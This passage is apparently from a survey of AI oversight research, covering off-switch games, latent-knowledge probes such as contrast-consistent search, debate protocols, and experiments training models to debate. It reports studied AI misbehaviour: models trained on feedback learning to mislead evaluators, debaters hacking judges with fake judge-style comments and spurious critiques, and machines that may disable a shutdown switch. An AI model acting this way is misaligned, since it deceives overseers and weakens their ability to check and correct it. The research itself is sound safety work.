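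Carey then hard-coded the machine to obey a shutdown command. The person can now ask for the safe action and stop the machine if it does something else. This earns 1 in nine cases out of ten and 0 in the tenth, or 0.9 on average. This approach works only while the machine can't avoid situations where the command applies. A large reward for shutting down makes the machine shut itself down even when nothing is wrong. A reward that exactly compensates it for shutting down leaves it indifferent, so a trivial gain, such as reusing the switch's parts, can lead it to avoid the switch. Carey recommended a small shutdown module whose code engineers could verify, so that safety wouldn't depend on the rest of the program being correct.

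One reply is that the machine could test its own model of the person. Smitha Milli and colleagues had proposed a machine that follows orders for a trial period, checks how well it could have predicted them, and defers permanently if it did badly. Carey answered that a machine might mistake two different actions for one. It would then see the person repeatedly choose what seemed to be a single action, predict this perfectly, and later perform the wrong action of the two.

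Another reply is that disobedience can be right. Milli and colleagues showed that when people err, a machine that acts on their inferred preferences can serve them better than one that follows instructions literally. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate over whether this effect of uncertainty is desirable or a flaw. Armstrong and Mindermann warned that a machine serving an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person.

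Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had themselves identified a further condition of their game: the person's decision is the machine's only source of information about the goal. If the machine has other sources, it may disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed this objection under the name "fully updated deference". Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips and is unsure only which colour people like best.

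A comment on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* concedes that a machine that has learned a person's preferences perfectly may not need to defer. The danger is a machine that is certain but wrong. For example, a machine convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream may dismiss a request for chocolate as a bias against admitting to plain tastes.

Later work has added more conditions. *Human Control* (2023) proves that CIRL machines shut down when they should under four conditions, including that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the machine knows everything the person observes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives an example in which the best machine doesn't always defer even to a rational person. The person knows only which version of an operating system is running, and the assistant knows only which version some file-deleting code works on. *The AI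 off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) again finds that uncertainty is necessary for deference when the person sometimes errs.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves an impossibility result for machines that simply maximise expected reward. In its setting, shutdown earns no reward, and the machine can rewire itself to receive more than twice any reward it could otherwise earn, so it has no reason to choose shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) surveys the conditions for deference, which again include well-calibrated uncertainty and a person whose interventions carry good information.

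These results identify the added assumption that the machine's uncertainty must cover whatever its designers got wrong. Theoretical games can't show whether a trained system satisfies this assumption. It is also unclear how to check this in a language model, which has no explicit list of the goals it considers possible.

### Finding what a model knows without labels

Human labels are a weak point in eliciting latent knowledge because a human simulator can match all of them. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels by using logical consistency. The answer to a clear question can't be both yes and no, and they argued that truth has consistency properties that "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy".

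Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), works as follows:

1. Write each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no".
2. Run the model on both versions and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and do the same for "no", so that the word itself no longer distinguishes them.
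4. Train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations, to give each version a probability of being true.

The probe learns by minimising

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²,

where p⁺ is the probability for the "yes" version and p⁻ for the "no" version. The first term is zero when the two add up to one. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues gave the models examples with wrong answers before each question, the accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed above 80%. CCS sorts answers into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true, so Burns and colleagues scored whichever labeling of the groups was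 more accurate.

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions satisfies the objective perfectly. Take whether a question contains the letter z. If it does, let the probe give the "yes" version 1 and the "no" version 0; if it doesn't, let the probe give 0 and 1. The probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so both terms vanish, although the probe has learned only spelling. They also proved that any probe, however imperfect, has a counterpart with the same score that sorts the questions in any way one chooses. (This second theorem uses a slightly corrected version of the formula.)

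The proof does not show whether training would find such a probe. A simple probe can detect only features that the activations represent in a simple form, and spelling may not be one of them, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments.

"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) and two other unsupervised methods on prompts that asked whether film reviews were positive or negative, with "Banana" added to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, the accuracy of all three methods fell to chance. Many of the CCS probes sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. When the prompt instead stated the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion and not the sentiment of the review. An instruction-tuned model showed a similar pattern, but clearly only when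 Alice repeated her view several times.

In another test, Alice correctly identified the topics of texts except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, gave her wrong answer for companies and did well on other topics. The other unsupervised methods stayed accurate. Farquhar and colleagues noted that the probe in the opinion experiment may instead have simply detected whether two words in the prompt matched.

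They also compared CCS with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data varies most and does not use negation. The two methods agreed far more often than independent methods would, which suggests that the consistency condition contributes little.

CCS therefore requires truth to be the most prominent difference left between the paired statements. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies this as an implicit assumption of the original method and tries to remove distracting features before the search. According to *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025), much of the variation in how well CCS performs comes from data sets that don't isolate exactly one difference. The paper offers a numerical check for this, which can show that a single feature stands out but not whether that feature is truth.

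Researchers have also tested the assumption on newer methods, and it often fails. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduces ICM, a method that searches for labels the model finds consistent with one another. When the task was to guess whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post, ICM made fuller use of the model's ability than prompts with weak human labels did. But when the task was to pick the better poem and the correct answer was always the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than chance, because the model had no reason to connect the sun with a poem's quality.

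*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) describes failures on more ordinary data than that test, which was designed to be impossible. On LIAR, a dataset of political claims, the prompts asked whether each claim was factually correct. All but one of the methods gave labels that matched the claim's political leaning better than its accuracy. On Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments, the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, but nearly all the methods tracked toxicity at least as closely. Some of the methods learned from easy labelled examples, so adding some supervision didn't remove the problem.

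There is some reason to expect models to represent truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) trained models on an artificial language in which true statements tend to appear near other true statements. Representing whether one statement is true helps a model predict the next, and the models developed an internal signal for truth. But the errors in that language were all random. Farquhar and colleagues expected trouble from shared false beliefs, such as those of a political group or a superstition, because representing these also helps a model predict internet text. Each such set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth, so stricter consistency tests wouldn't necessarily distinguish them from it.

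## Proofs that a repaired debate works under stated conditions

An impossibility proof shows that a goal needs some further assumption, while a proof that a method works has to list its assumptions, so readers can ask whether each one holds. The 2018 debate theorem assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, which no real system has. Two later theorems replace that assumption with conditions that real systems might meet.

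### Debate on a limited budget

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced doubly-efficient debate, which limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. They represent human judgement as an oracle, which in complexity theory is a source of answers that a computation can query but can't inspect.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan is to search the literature, discard studies with clear methodological flaws, keep randomised trials that measured exam performance after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. A model can follow this plan by predicting, for each study, whether an expert would see a clear flaw. If there are a thousand predictions, checking all of them takes a thousand human judgements. Debate reduces this to one:

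1. Alice writes out every step of the work, including her prediction of each human judgement.
2. Bob points to one step that he claims is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, asking a person at most one question. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

Bob can find any mistake Alice made by redoing the work, and if she made none, he has nothing to point to. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the honest side can win using little more computation than the task takes, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the task.

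They extended the result to questions on which people disagree. For these questions, Alice predicts how likely each answer is, and if Bob disputes a prediction, the judge samples enough human answers to test it. They also wrote this theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs.

The new condition is that the honest debater must be able to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues called this a key limitation, and the full argument can be far too long to write out.

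Recursion would reduce how much Alice has to write. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each step unpacks into 1,000 smaller ones that people can check. The full version has a million steps, but Alice writes only 2,000 if she gives her own 1,000 and unpacks the one that Bob disputes. However, this brings back obfuscated arguments. For example, Alice could claim, range by range, that a number has no prime factors when it has two secret ones.

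*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a repair in which Bob tests whether Alice could know what she claims. He multiplies two primes he has chosen and asks a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate about the factors of the product. If the copy claims to know, Bob can expose it, because he has the answer. For this test, Bob has to invent questions that look like the disputed ones and whose answers he knows. For some puzzles built on cryptographic functions, inventing such a question is as hard as solving one. A commenter added that the copy could answer "I don't know". The reply was that this would count against Alice only if Bob's questions were provably about as hard as hers, and nobody knew how to state that condition usefully.

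### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes Bob's task from finding the flaw in Alice's argument to only estimating how likely each part of it is to be true. Similarly, a code reviewer might say that a sprawling function probably contains a bug without knowing where. Alice, the prover, must then show that one of Bob's estimates is wrong.

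The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, which can depend on how the earlier ones turn out.
4. A random draw, using Bob's probabilities, settles which subclaims count as true, and these determine whether the main claim does. If Bob's estimates for the parts imply a different probability from the one he gave for the whole, Alice gains points on average if she named the direction of the error, and loses points if she named the wrong one.
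5. Alice picks a subclaim, which becomes the main claim of the next round.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim directly. Alice gains if Bob's estimate was wrong in the direction she named.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also receives a small reward at the start if a random draw from Bob's first estimate matches her answer. The stakes rise each round by an amount that depends on how sensitive the argument is to small errors.

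### Why an honest prover comes out ahead

Suppose an error of a given size in Bob's estimates for the parts can shift his estimate for the whole by at most four times as much. The stakes then rise fourfold each round. With a starting payment of 1 point and two rounds of splitting, the stakes are 4 points for the first round, 16 for the second and 64 for the human judgement.

Alice correctly answers yes, and Bob dishonestly puts the probability at 20%. His lie reduces her average starting payment from 1 point to 0.2. From then on he has to keep his estimates consistent, and he can choose when to stop lying:

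| When Bob stops lying | Error he can no longer hide | Stake | Alice's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| When he estimates the subclaims | 80 percentage points | 4 | 3.2 |
| When he estimates the parts of one subclaim | 20 percentage points | 16 | 3.2 |
| Never, so the human judgement exposes him | 5 percentage points | 64 | 3.2 |

In the last row, Bob puts each subclaim at 80%, which can be consistent with 20% for the whole. He puts each part of the chosen subclaim at 95%, which can be consistent with 80%. His error shrinks to a quarter at each level, but the stake quadruples, so he loses 3.2 points wherever he stops. The lie saved him only 0.8 points, so he would have done better to be honest. An honest Alice therefore averages at least 1 point against any opponent.

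### Why obfuscation earns about nothing

Now suppose Alice lies. She splits a false claim into 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Under the older rules, Bob had to pick one, with a 1 in 100 chance of being right. Under the repaired rules, he gives every subclaim a 99% chance of being true. Because his estimates can depend on earlier outcomes, he can also make exactly one subclaim come out false in every draw. He gives the first a 1 in 100 chance of being false, the second 1 in 99 if the first came out true, and so on. The subclaims then always imply that the main claim is false, as Bob said at the start.

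Alice must bet that one of the estimates is too high or too low. If she bets that 99% is too low, she gains 1% of the stake 99 times in 100 and loses 99% of it the other time, so she gains nothing on average. The opposite bet also averages zero. She gets no initial reward either, because Bob's first estimate contradicts her answer. She therefore earns 0 points for lying, when she would have earned 1 for being honest.

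The general proof shows that for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob with moderately more computing power can give estimates that she can't distinguish, on average, from the truth. The construction starts with arbitrary estimates, then repeatedly looks for a bet that would let Alice profit from them and adjusts the estimates to remove the profit. The number of adjustments is limited, which keeps Bob's strategy fairly small.

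This procedure can't be run in practice, because each adjustment uses the true answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved only that a suitable Bob exists, so developers would have to hope that training finds him. Because Bob has to adapt to Alice, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommended updating him several times for each update to her. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou report that their attempt to train language models on the protocol failed.

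The guarantee also concerns averages over many questions. If Alice has the right kind of argument for 99% of questions and knows the answers to its parts for 99%, she will get fewer than 5% of questions wrong once training settles. This doesn't ensure that the judge can tell who is right in any particular debate.

### Stability in numbers

The most discussed condition is stability, which means that small errors in the estimated probabilities of subclaims can't overturn the main claim. The multiplier ρ, which is four in the example, measures stability. If every estimate is off by at most ε, the conclusion is off by at most ρ × ε, so a lower ρ means a more stable argument.

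Compare two arguments with 69 parts, all of them true. In the first, a mathematical proof, the conclusion needs every step. In the second, the conclusion holds as long as at least 35 of 69 pieces of evidence do. Bob puts every part at 99% instead of 100%:

| Argument | ρ | Conclusion if errors are independent | Lowest possible estimate for the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step needed | 69 | 50% | 31% |
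| At least 35 of 69 pieces needed | about 2 | almost 100% | 98% |

If each of the proof's 69 steps is 99% likely to be correct instead of certain, the whole proof is only about 50% likely to be correct, since 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. Bob can therefore be far off about the whole proof while being almost right about every step Alice could challenge. Errors of this size barely change the second argument, even if they combine in the worst way.

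Unstable arguments require more computing power because the stakes have to grow by a factor of ρ each round. Suppose every claim splits into 16 parts and the splitting goes five levels deep, which gives 16⁵, or about a million, final claims. If each claim survives unless at least four of its parts fail, ρ is 4 and the starting reward is 1/4⁶ = 1/4,096 of the last stake. If every part is needed, ρ is 16 and the starting reward is about one 17-millionth of the last stake. Alice gets this reward for a correct answer, so the errors in Bob's estimates must be small enough not to outweigh it. The proof's bound on Bob's computing power grows with the square of the accuracy he needs.

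When every part is needed, then, the protocol saves little over checking a final claim at random, which debate was supposed to avoid.

The 2025 proof contained an error that came from its definition of stability, which limited how far off each estimate could be given the outcomes of the earlier subclaims. Three researchers found the error and became co-authors of a corrected version, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues had published by July 2026. The corrected definition, used here, concerns the overall probability of each subclaim and allows errors in the estimates to combine in any way.

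### The other conditions

In the discussion of the protocol that Brown-Cohen and Irving posted in June 2025, Irving listed two requirements besides stability. One is compactness, which keeps the tree of subclaims small. Barnes observed that compactness and stability trade off against each other, and that what matters is how quickly evidence about who is lying builds up as the debate moves down the tree. A shallow tree can tolerate less stable splits. Each split must also have few parts, because the bound on Bob's computing power grows exponentially with their number. With 16 parts per split, the bound includes a factor of more than four billion. The proof needs this upper limit, but a trained Bob might manage with far less computing power.

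Finally, an honest Alice must know the answer to every subclaim she makes. Irving explained that she could otherwise easily make her argument stable by rewriting the problem in an algebraic form that spreads each fact over a huge number of related questions, so that a few errors wouldn't matter. But nobody could answer those questions.

A commenter, Gurkenglas, raised another condition by asking what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. In the example with 100 subclaims, suppose Alice planted the false one herself. Bob still gives it a 99% chance of being true. She picks it, bets that his estimate is too high, and collects 99% of the stake when a person judges it false. Training would then reward her for hiding flaws.

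Irving replied that the two debaters are assumed to have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. In the proofs, both can call the same set of functions. The paper wrote its premises in symbols, but Irving acknowledged that it hadn't stated this assumption outright. He explained that he and his colleagues had worked with similar debaters for years. The assumption matters a great deal in practice because, he wrote, the guarantee fails if Alice is a stronger or very different model.

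Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, objected that debate needs two equally able models, at least one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. They studied protocols with a single untrusted prover. Their main condition is that the result of a computation stays the same if a small fraction of the answers it relies on are wrong. If the result stays the same with errors in up to 1% of the answers, a cheating prover has to falsify more than 1% to change it, and checking 300 answers at random will catch at least one false answer with a probability of about 95%.

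Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such protocol works for every computation. If the result depends on every answer, the judge has to check them all. A protocol without a second debater therefore doesn't require two equally able debaters, but it still requires a condition much like stability.

### Where stable arguments could come from

The 2025 paper described a way to make unstable arguments stable. If every human judgement an argument relies on has enough independent pieces of evidence, a majority vote over the evidence replaces each fragile judgement with a robust one. John von Neumann had used a similar idea to design reliable machines from unreliable parts. The corrected version of the paper omits this construction.

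The difficulty is that the pieces of evidence must be independent. Ten news reports that all rely on the same leaked document count as one piece of evidence, and a judge who reads only the reports may not notice. A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, considers a shared blind spot that has a 1% chance of making every piece fail together. The vote then fails 1% of the time, however many pieces there are. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had acknowledged that the protocol can't check independence and that someone has to establish it by other means. To reduce human error, Chen and colleagues similarly suggest rephrasing a question or asking several people, then taking the majority answer. This may not help when people make the same mistakes, and Ought's film-review judges tended to err in the same direction.

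Stable arguments seem to suit some kinds of work better than others. A medical conclusion drawn from many trials may still hold without a few of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine Alice supplying enough software tests that the code probably works even if Bob doubts each one, though this fails if there is a bug that all the tests miss. The legal contract that motivated doubly-efficient debate is harder, because the claim that it is sound depends on every passage.

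### Does the protocol solve the original problem?

Barnes praised the technical work but wrote that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split up tasks. She found the paper's title "a bit misleading". Her main point was that the protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020.

In the example of the number with secret factors, prover-estimator debate stops the dishonest debater, who claims that no range contains a factor, from gaining an advantage. But the honest debater's proof needs every step, so it is unstable and the protocol can guarantee the honest debater little. A judge could already have achieved the same result by rejecting every suspicious argument, but Barnes wanted a way to tell the honest argument from the dishonest one.

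She thought the difference was whether the debaters could find a flaw. Mathematicians' concepts let them judge quickly whether a lemma is right, so they would soon find any flaw in the proof, but nothing helps them choose among the ranges. A protocol that detected this difference could accept long, fragile arguments from debaters who would notice a mistake. It still wouldn't elicit knowledge for which a model has no argument that people can understand, which is the hardest part of eliciting latent knowledge.

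Pfau thought the result should matter to anyone who had believed that obfuscation lets liars win. He also suggested that Barnes might doubt its practical relevance because it proves only that a suitable Bob exists. He thought much depended on how expensive it is to train with debate, since current language models already carry over some reliability from questions with checkable answers to questions whose answers are harder to check.

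Brown-Cohen and Irving described stability as "required for usefulness, but not for safety". If Alice's argument is unstable, an honest Alice may not be able to win, but a dishonest one still can't benefit. Developers could also detect the failure because Alice's average score would stay below a known threshold. But the paper qualified this for arguments made stable by majority vote. If the evidence isn't independent, the vote can support a false conclusion, so in that case safety does depend on the condition.

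Both sides agree that the theorem leaves open how many real questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving listed this among their open problems, along with whether people can tell when pieces of evidence are independent. No theorem can settle how common stable arguments are, because that depends on which questions people will ask and how models come to know the answers.

Charlie Steiner asked what happens if people have a systematic bias, such as always rating claims with a negative tone as improbable. Alice can exploit the bias because she writes the subclaims and chooses which to pursue. Bob could try to predict the biased judgements, but they may be inconsistent with one another. His estimates would then be inconsistent too, and Alice could score points for that.

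Irving conceded that this is "a big issue". He described debate as a shortcut for a much larger process in which people would judge every branch of an argument. If their judgement is biased, the larger process can reach a wrong answer, and a debate that reproduces it perfectly will reach the same wrong answer. Some protocols might tolerate certain kinds of systematic error, but he said much more work was needed. His example was automated safety research, which many organisations plan to supervise with such methods, even though people like to believe that a new safety scheme will work. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements.

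## Training real models to debate

The theorem behind prover-estimator debate relies on training to find a suitable estimator, and people who play dishonest debaters get little practice. Reinforcement learning makes a model's rewarded outputs more likely, so over tens of thousands of debates it can strengthen whatever wins. The models should become more honest if honest arguments win most often, but if a certain tone or format sways the judge more reliably, they should learn that instead. Only a training run can show which happens with a particular judge.

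The arguments for debate assumed that a fixed judge can withstand models optimised to convince it, that a critic does no harm when every successful attack earns it a reward, and that models can learn the behaviour a theorem identifies as optimal. Training real models to debate tests these assumptions.

### Optimising for human approval

In the usual method of training on human feedback, developers fit a reward model to people's ratings and then train the language model to score highly on it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues applied this method to two small models with 7 billion parameters each. One answered two-choice questions about long passages, and the other wrote programs. 35 readers and 10 students with programming experience spent 150 hours judging outputs, without knowing whether each was produced before or after the training.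 They had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program.

Training made people approve the outputs more often but barely made the outputs more correct:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate before | Evaluators' error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions; reward model fitted to general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions; reward model fitted to judgements on this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
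| Programs; reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

An error rate of 58.5% on two-choice questions is worse than guessing. After the model was trained with that reward model, people accepted 65.1% of its wrong answers, up from 41.0%. It had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. The programming reward imitated how people checked programs in a pilot study, where they used an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. After training, incorrect programs passed evaluators' tests more often and were harder to read.

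Nobody had prompted or rewarded the models specifically for misleading people. The time limits were tight, and evaluators with a day for each program would have caught more mistakes, but training needs too many ratings for most raters to spend that long on each one. The models were also weak by current standards, so the experiment is better evidence of how the pressure works than of how often today's models mislead people.

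### The first trained debaters

Anthropic had already trained debaters in 2023, starting from its model Claude 2. Two copies argued for different answers to a question about a passage that the judge couldn't read. Neither copy saw the other's argument, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Anthropic trained the judge at the same time, using correct answers. Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. However, Anthropic found no strong link between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy, which suggests that most of the gain came from training the judge.

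The link between debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy did appear in a later experiment. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to debate similar questions. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had tuned on human verdicts and then left unchanged. As the debaters improved, the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate.

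Arnesen and colleagues also trained consultants, each arguing alone for an assigned answer that was right half the time. After training, the judge sided with consultants 50% of the time, up from 36%, but it didn't become more accurate. The trained consultant quoted the passage 70% less than before, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first. The trained debaters nearly doubled their use of quotations. The researchers then used GPT-4o as a second judge. Success with the first judge and success with the second had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, so the consultants had probably learned what persuaded one particular model. Winning a judge's approval by exploiting its weaknesses is called judge hacking.

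Rebuttal seems to have contributed little to these results. The judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant, 75% when it read two consultants side by side, and 77% with a debate. Single-turn debates, in which neither debater could reply to the other, produced equally accurate verdicts. The judge gained mainly from seeing the evidence for both answers. Since the experimenters assigned the answers, the experiment couldn't show whether debate teaches a model to choose true ones.

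### Better answers and spurious critiques

More recent experiments let one debater choose its own answer. In July 2026, a team from MATS, a mentorship programme for AI safety researchers, published a training run on competition mathematics. A proposer solves a problem, a critic attacks the solution, and a judge accepts or rejects it. Copies of the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B played both debaters, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. The team compared four ways of rewarding the proposer:

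- **True answers:** the proposer earns a reward when its answer is correct.
- **Consultancy:** the proposer alone has to convince the judge.
- **Two-turn debate:** the judge reads the solution and one critique.
- **Four-turn debate:** the proposer also writes a rebuttal, and the critic makes a closing statement.

As the team expected, true answers gave the best results and consultancy the worst, with the debates in between. The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in all four cases. When the team used Qwen itself as the judge, the differences largely disappeared, because Qwen could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly from the start.

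In the four-turn debate with the weaker judge, the share of correct verdicts fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mostly because the judge was rejecting correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the four-turn version, it would first agree that a solution looked right, then denounce it in the closing statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. The stronger judge's verdicts also got worse, but more gradually.

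A proposer can still improve under such a judge because training compares each solution with other attempts at the same problem. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, it rejects most correct work, but a correct solution gets twice the reward on average, so training favours it. If the critic's attacks lower both rates to 5%, correct solutions no longer get more reward than wrong ones, and the proposer can't learn from the difference.

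The results come from a single random seed, and the team had put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts and hadn't tried leaving the critic untrained. They were more confident that the spurious critiques arose because the critic was rewarded for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong, not for being honest, and always spoke last. They expected other models to behave similarly under these rules. They estimated that a run of 100 steps, or about 51,000 debates, cost around $250.

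### Debate with a word limit

The following month, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) reported a larger Google DeepMind experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They thought the MATS team had started with a model that had nearly mastered its problems, which led the team to restrict the model's reasoning artificially. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on harder problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed. It could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, slightly more than the trained model at the start, but the trained model soon overtook it.

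The trained model plays both Alice, who writes a solution, and Bob, who criticises it. The judge gives eight independent verdicts. If six favour Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25. The baseline has no Bob, so the judge reads only Alice's solution. Training on the true answers shows what a perfect judge would achieve.

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
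| Judge reads Alice's solution | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads Bob's critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on true answers (2.1 of 4.7 points). Its more important advantage was that Alice's accuracy stayed close to its peak, while in the baseline her accuracy fell after peaking even as her reward kept rising. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so a method that declines afterwards is hard to use even if its peak is high.

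In the baseline, Alice learned to insert comments made to look as if the judge or Bob had written them. These appeared in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Kenton and colleagues tracked the damage with the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, because accuracy can hide it. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that accepts 63 of the correct ones and 15 of the wrong ones is right 78% of the time, with a correlation of 0.44. If it later accepts 69 correct and 27 wrong ones, its accuracy drops only to 72%, but the correlation drops to 0.20. Under debate, the correlation held up for much longer.

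Some of this advantage may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, so hacking might have taken longer to appear even without debate. Slower training doesn't explain debate's higher peak, though the difference is only 2 points. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate's peak is better at 99.9%, but acknowledged this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

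The DeepMind team checked for the instability that Irving and Barnes had worried about by pitting each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Alice improved until about 40% of the way through training and Bob until about 25%. Their results then levelled off without clear cycles.

All these debate runs limited Bob to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues concluded that models trained with debate will probably learn to hack the judge by default unless developers restrict the players. But a limit may not leave Bob room to explain a subtle mistake, as had happened with the 250-character limit in OpenAI's physics debates. A short exchange about one solution also leaves little room for obfuscated arguments, so the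 experiment can't show whether models would discover them through training.

Instructions could not replace the limit. One prompt told Bob to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely by the end, when he behaved like a Bob told to attack. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems. When Alice's prompt told her to give wrong answers, she also complied at first, then went back to solving the problems correctly because that earned more reward. Kenton and colleagues called this a mild test, since a prompt is easier to override than a goal acquired in training.

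### What helped the judge and what didn't

To see whether longer debates help a weaker judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's hidden reasoning and limited its assessments to fewer than fifty words. Its verdicts stayed most reliable when Alice could also rebut Bob's critique, and least reliable when Bob was absent. With the rebuttal, Alice was nearly as accurate as she had been in an ordinary debate before the judge was weakened. The arguments were poor. Bob made up quotations or claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and Alice replied in capital letters with accusations of her own.

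Two methods without an opponent failed. In one, the judge compared two solutions and chose the better, which made hacking faster. In the other, which resembles factored cognition, Alice had to write numbered steps of limited length so the judge could check each one separately. Its accuracy peaked lower than the baseline's and then fell faster. Kenton and colleagues suspected that the format took effort away from the mathematics.

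They also tested whether a model that can identify the correct answer can persuade a weaker judge to accept it. Bob learned to classify solutions as right or wrong when he was rewarded for that directly, but he learned only slowly when his reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too unlikely to change its verdict. Either problem would limit how much debate can achieve, even with an honest and well-informed critic.

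When models were trained on a fifth of the problems, their mathematical skill carried over to new problems less well than before, but their ability to win the judge's approval carried over almost as well. Kenton and colleagues suggested that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same on every problem, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics. If so, a model could learn to hack the judge on every problem by training on a few where the judge is easy to fool.

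### If only the first answer counts

In a post that shares the paper's title, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton reply that Bob's behaviour matters less because developers would keep only Alice's first answer and throw away the rest of the debate. They compare Bob to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest possible case whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, Bob may lie without anything having gone wrong, provided that his attacks force Alice to write solutions that hold up.

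There is some evidence that a debater can improve in training even when its opponent makes false criticisms. The MATS team's proposer improved while the critic was making spurious attacks. In some of the DeepMind runs with a weakened judge, Bob was prompted to mislead and reported nonexistent arithmetic errors throughout training. The judge accepted these claims and its verdicts got worse, but Alice's accuracy improved about as much as it did with an ordinary Bob.

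The reply holds only while the judge can tell better solutions from worse ones. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that Alice's accuracy collapsed when Bob's visible output had no limit. On tasks without an answer key, developers wouldn't foresee the collapse. They would have to choose the limit in advance using other tasks and hope that it also works on these.

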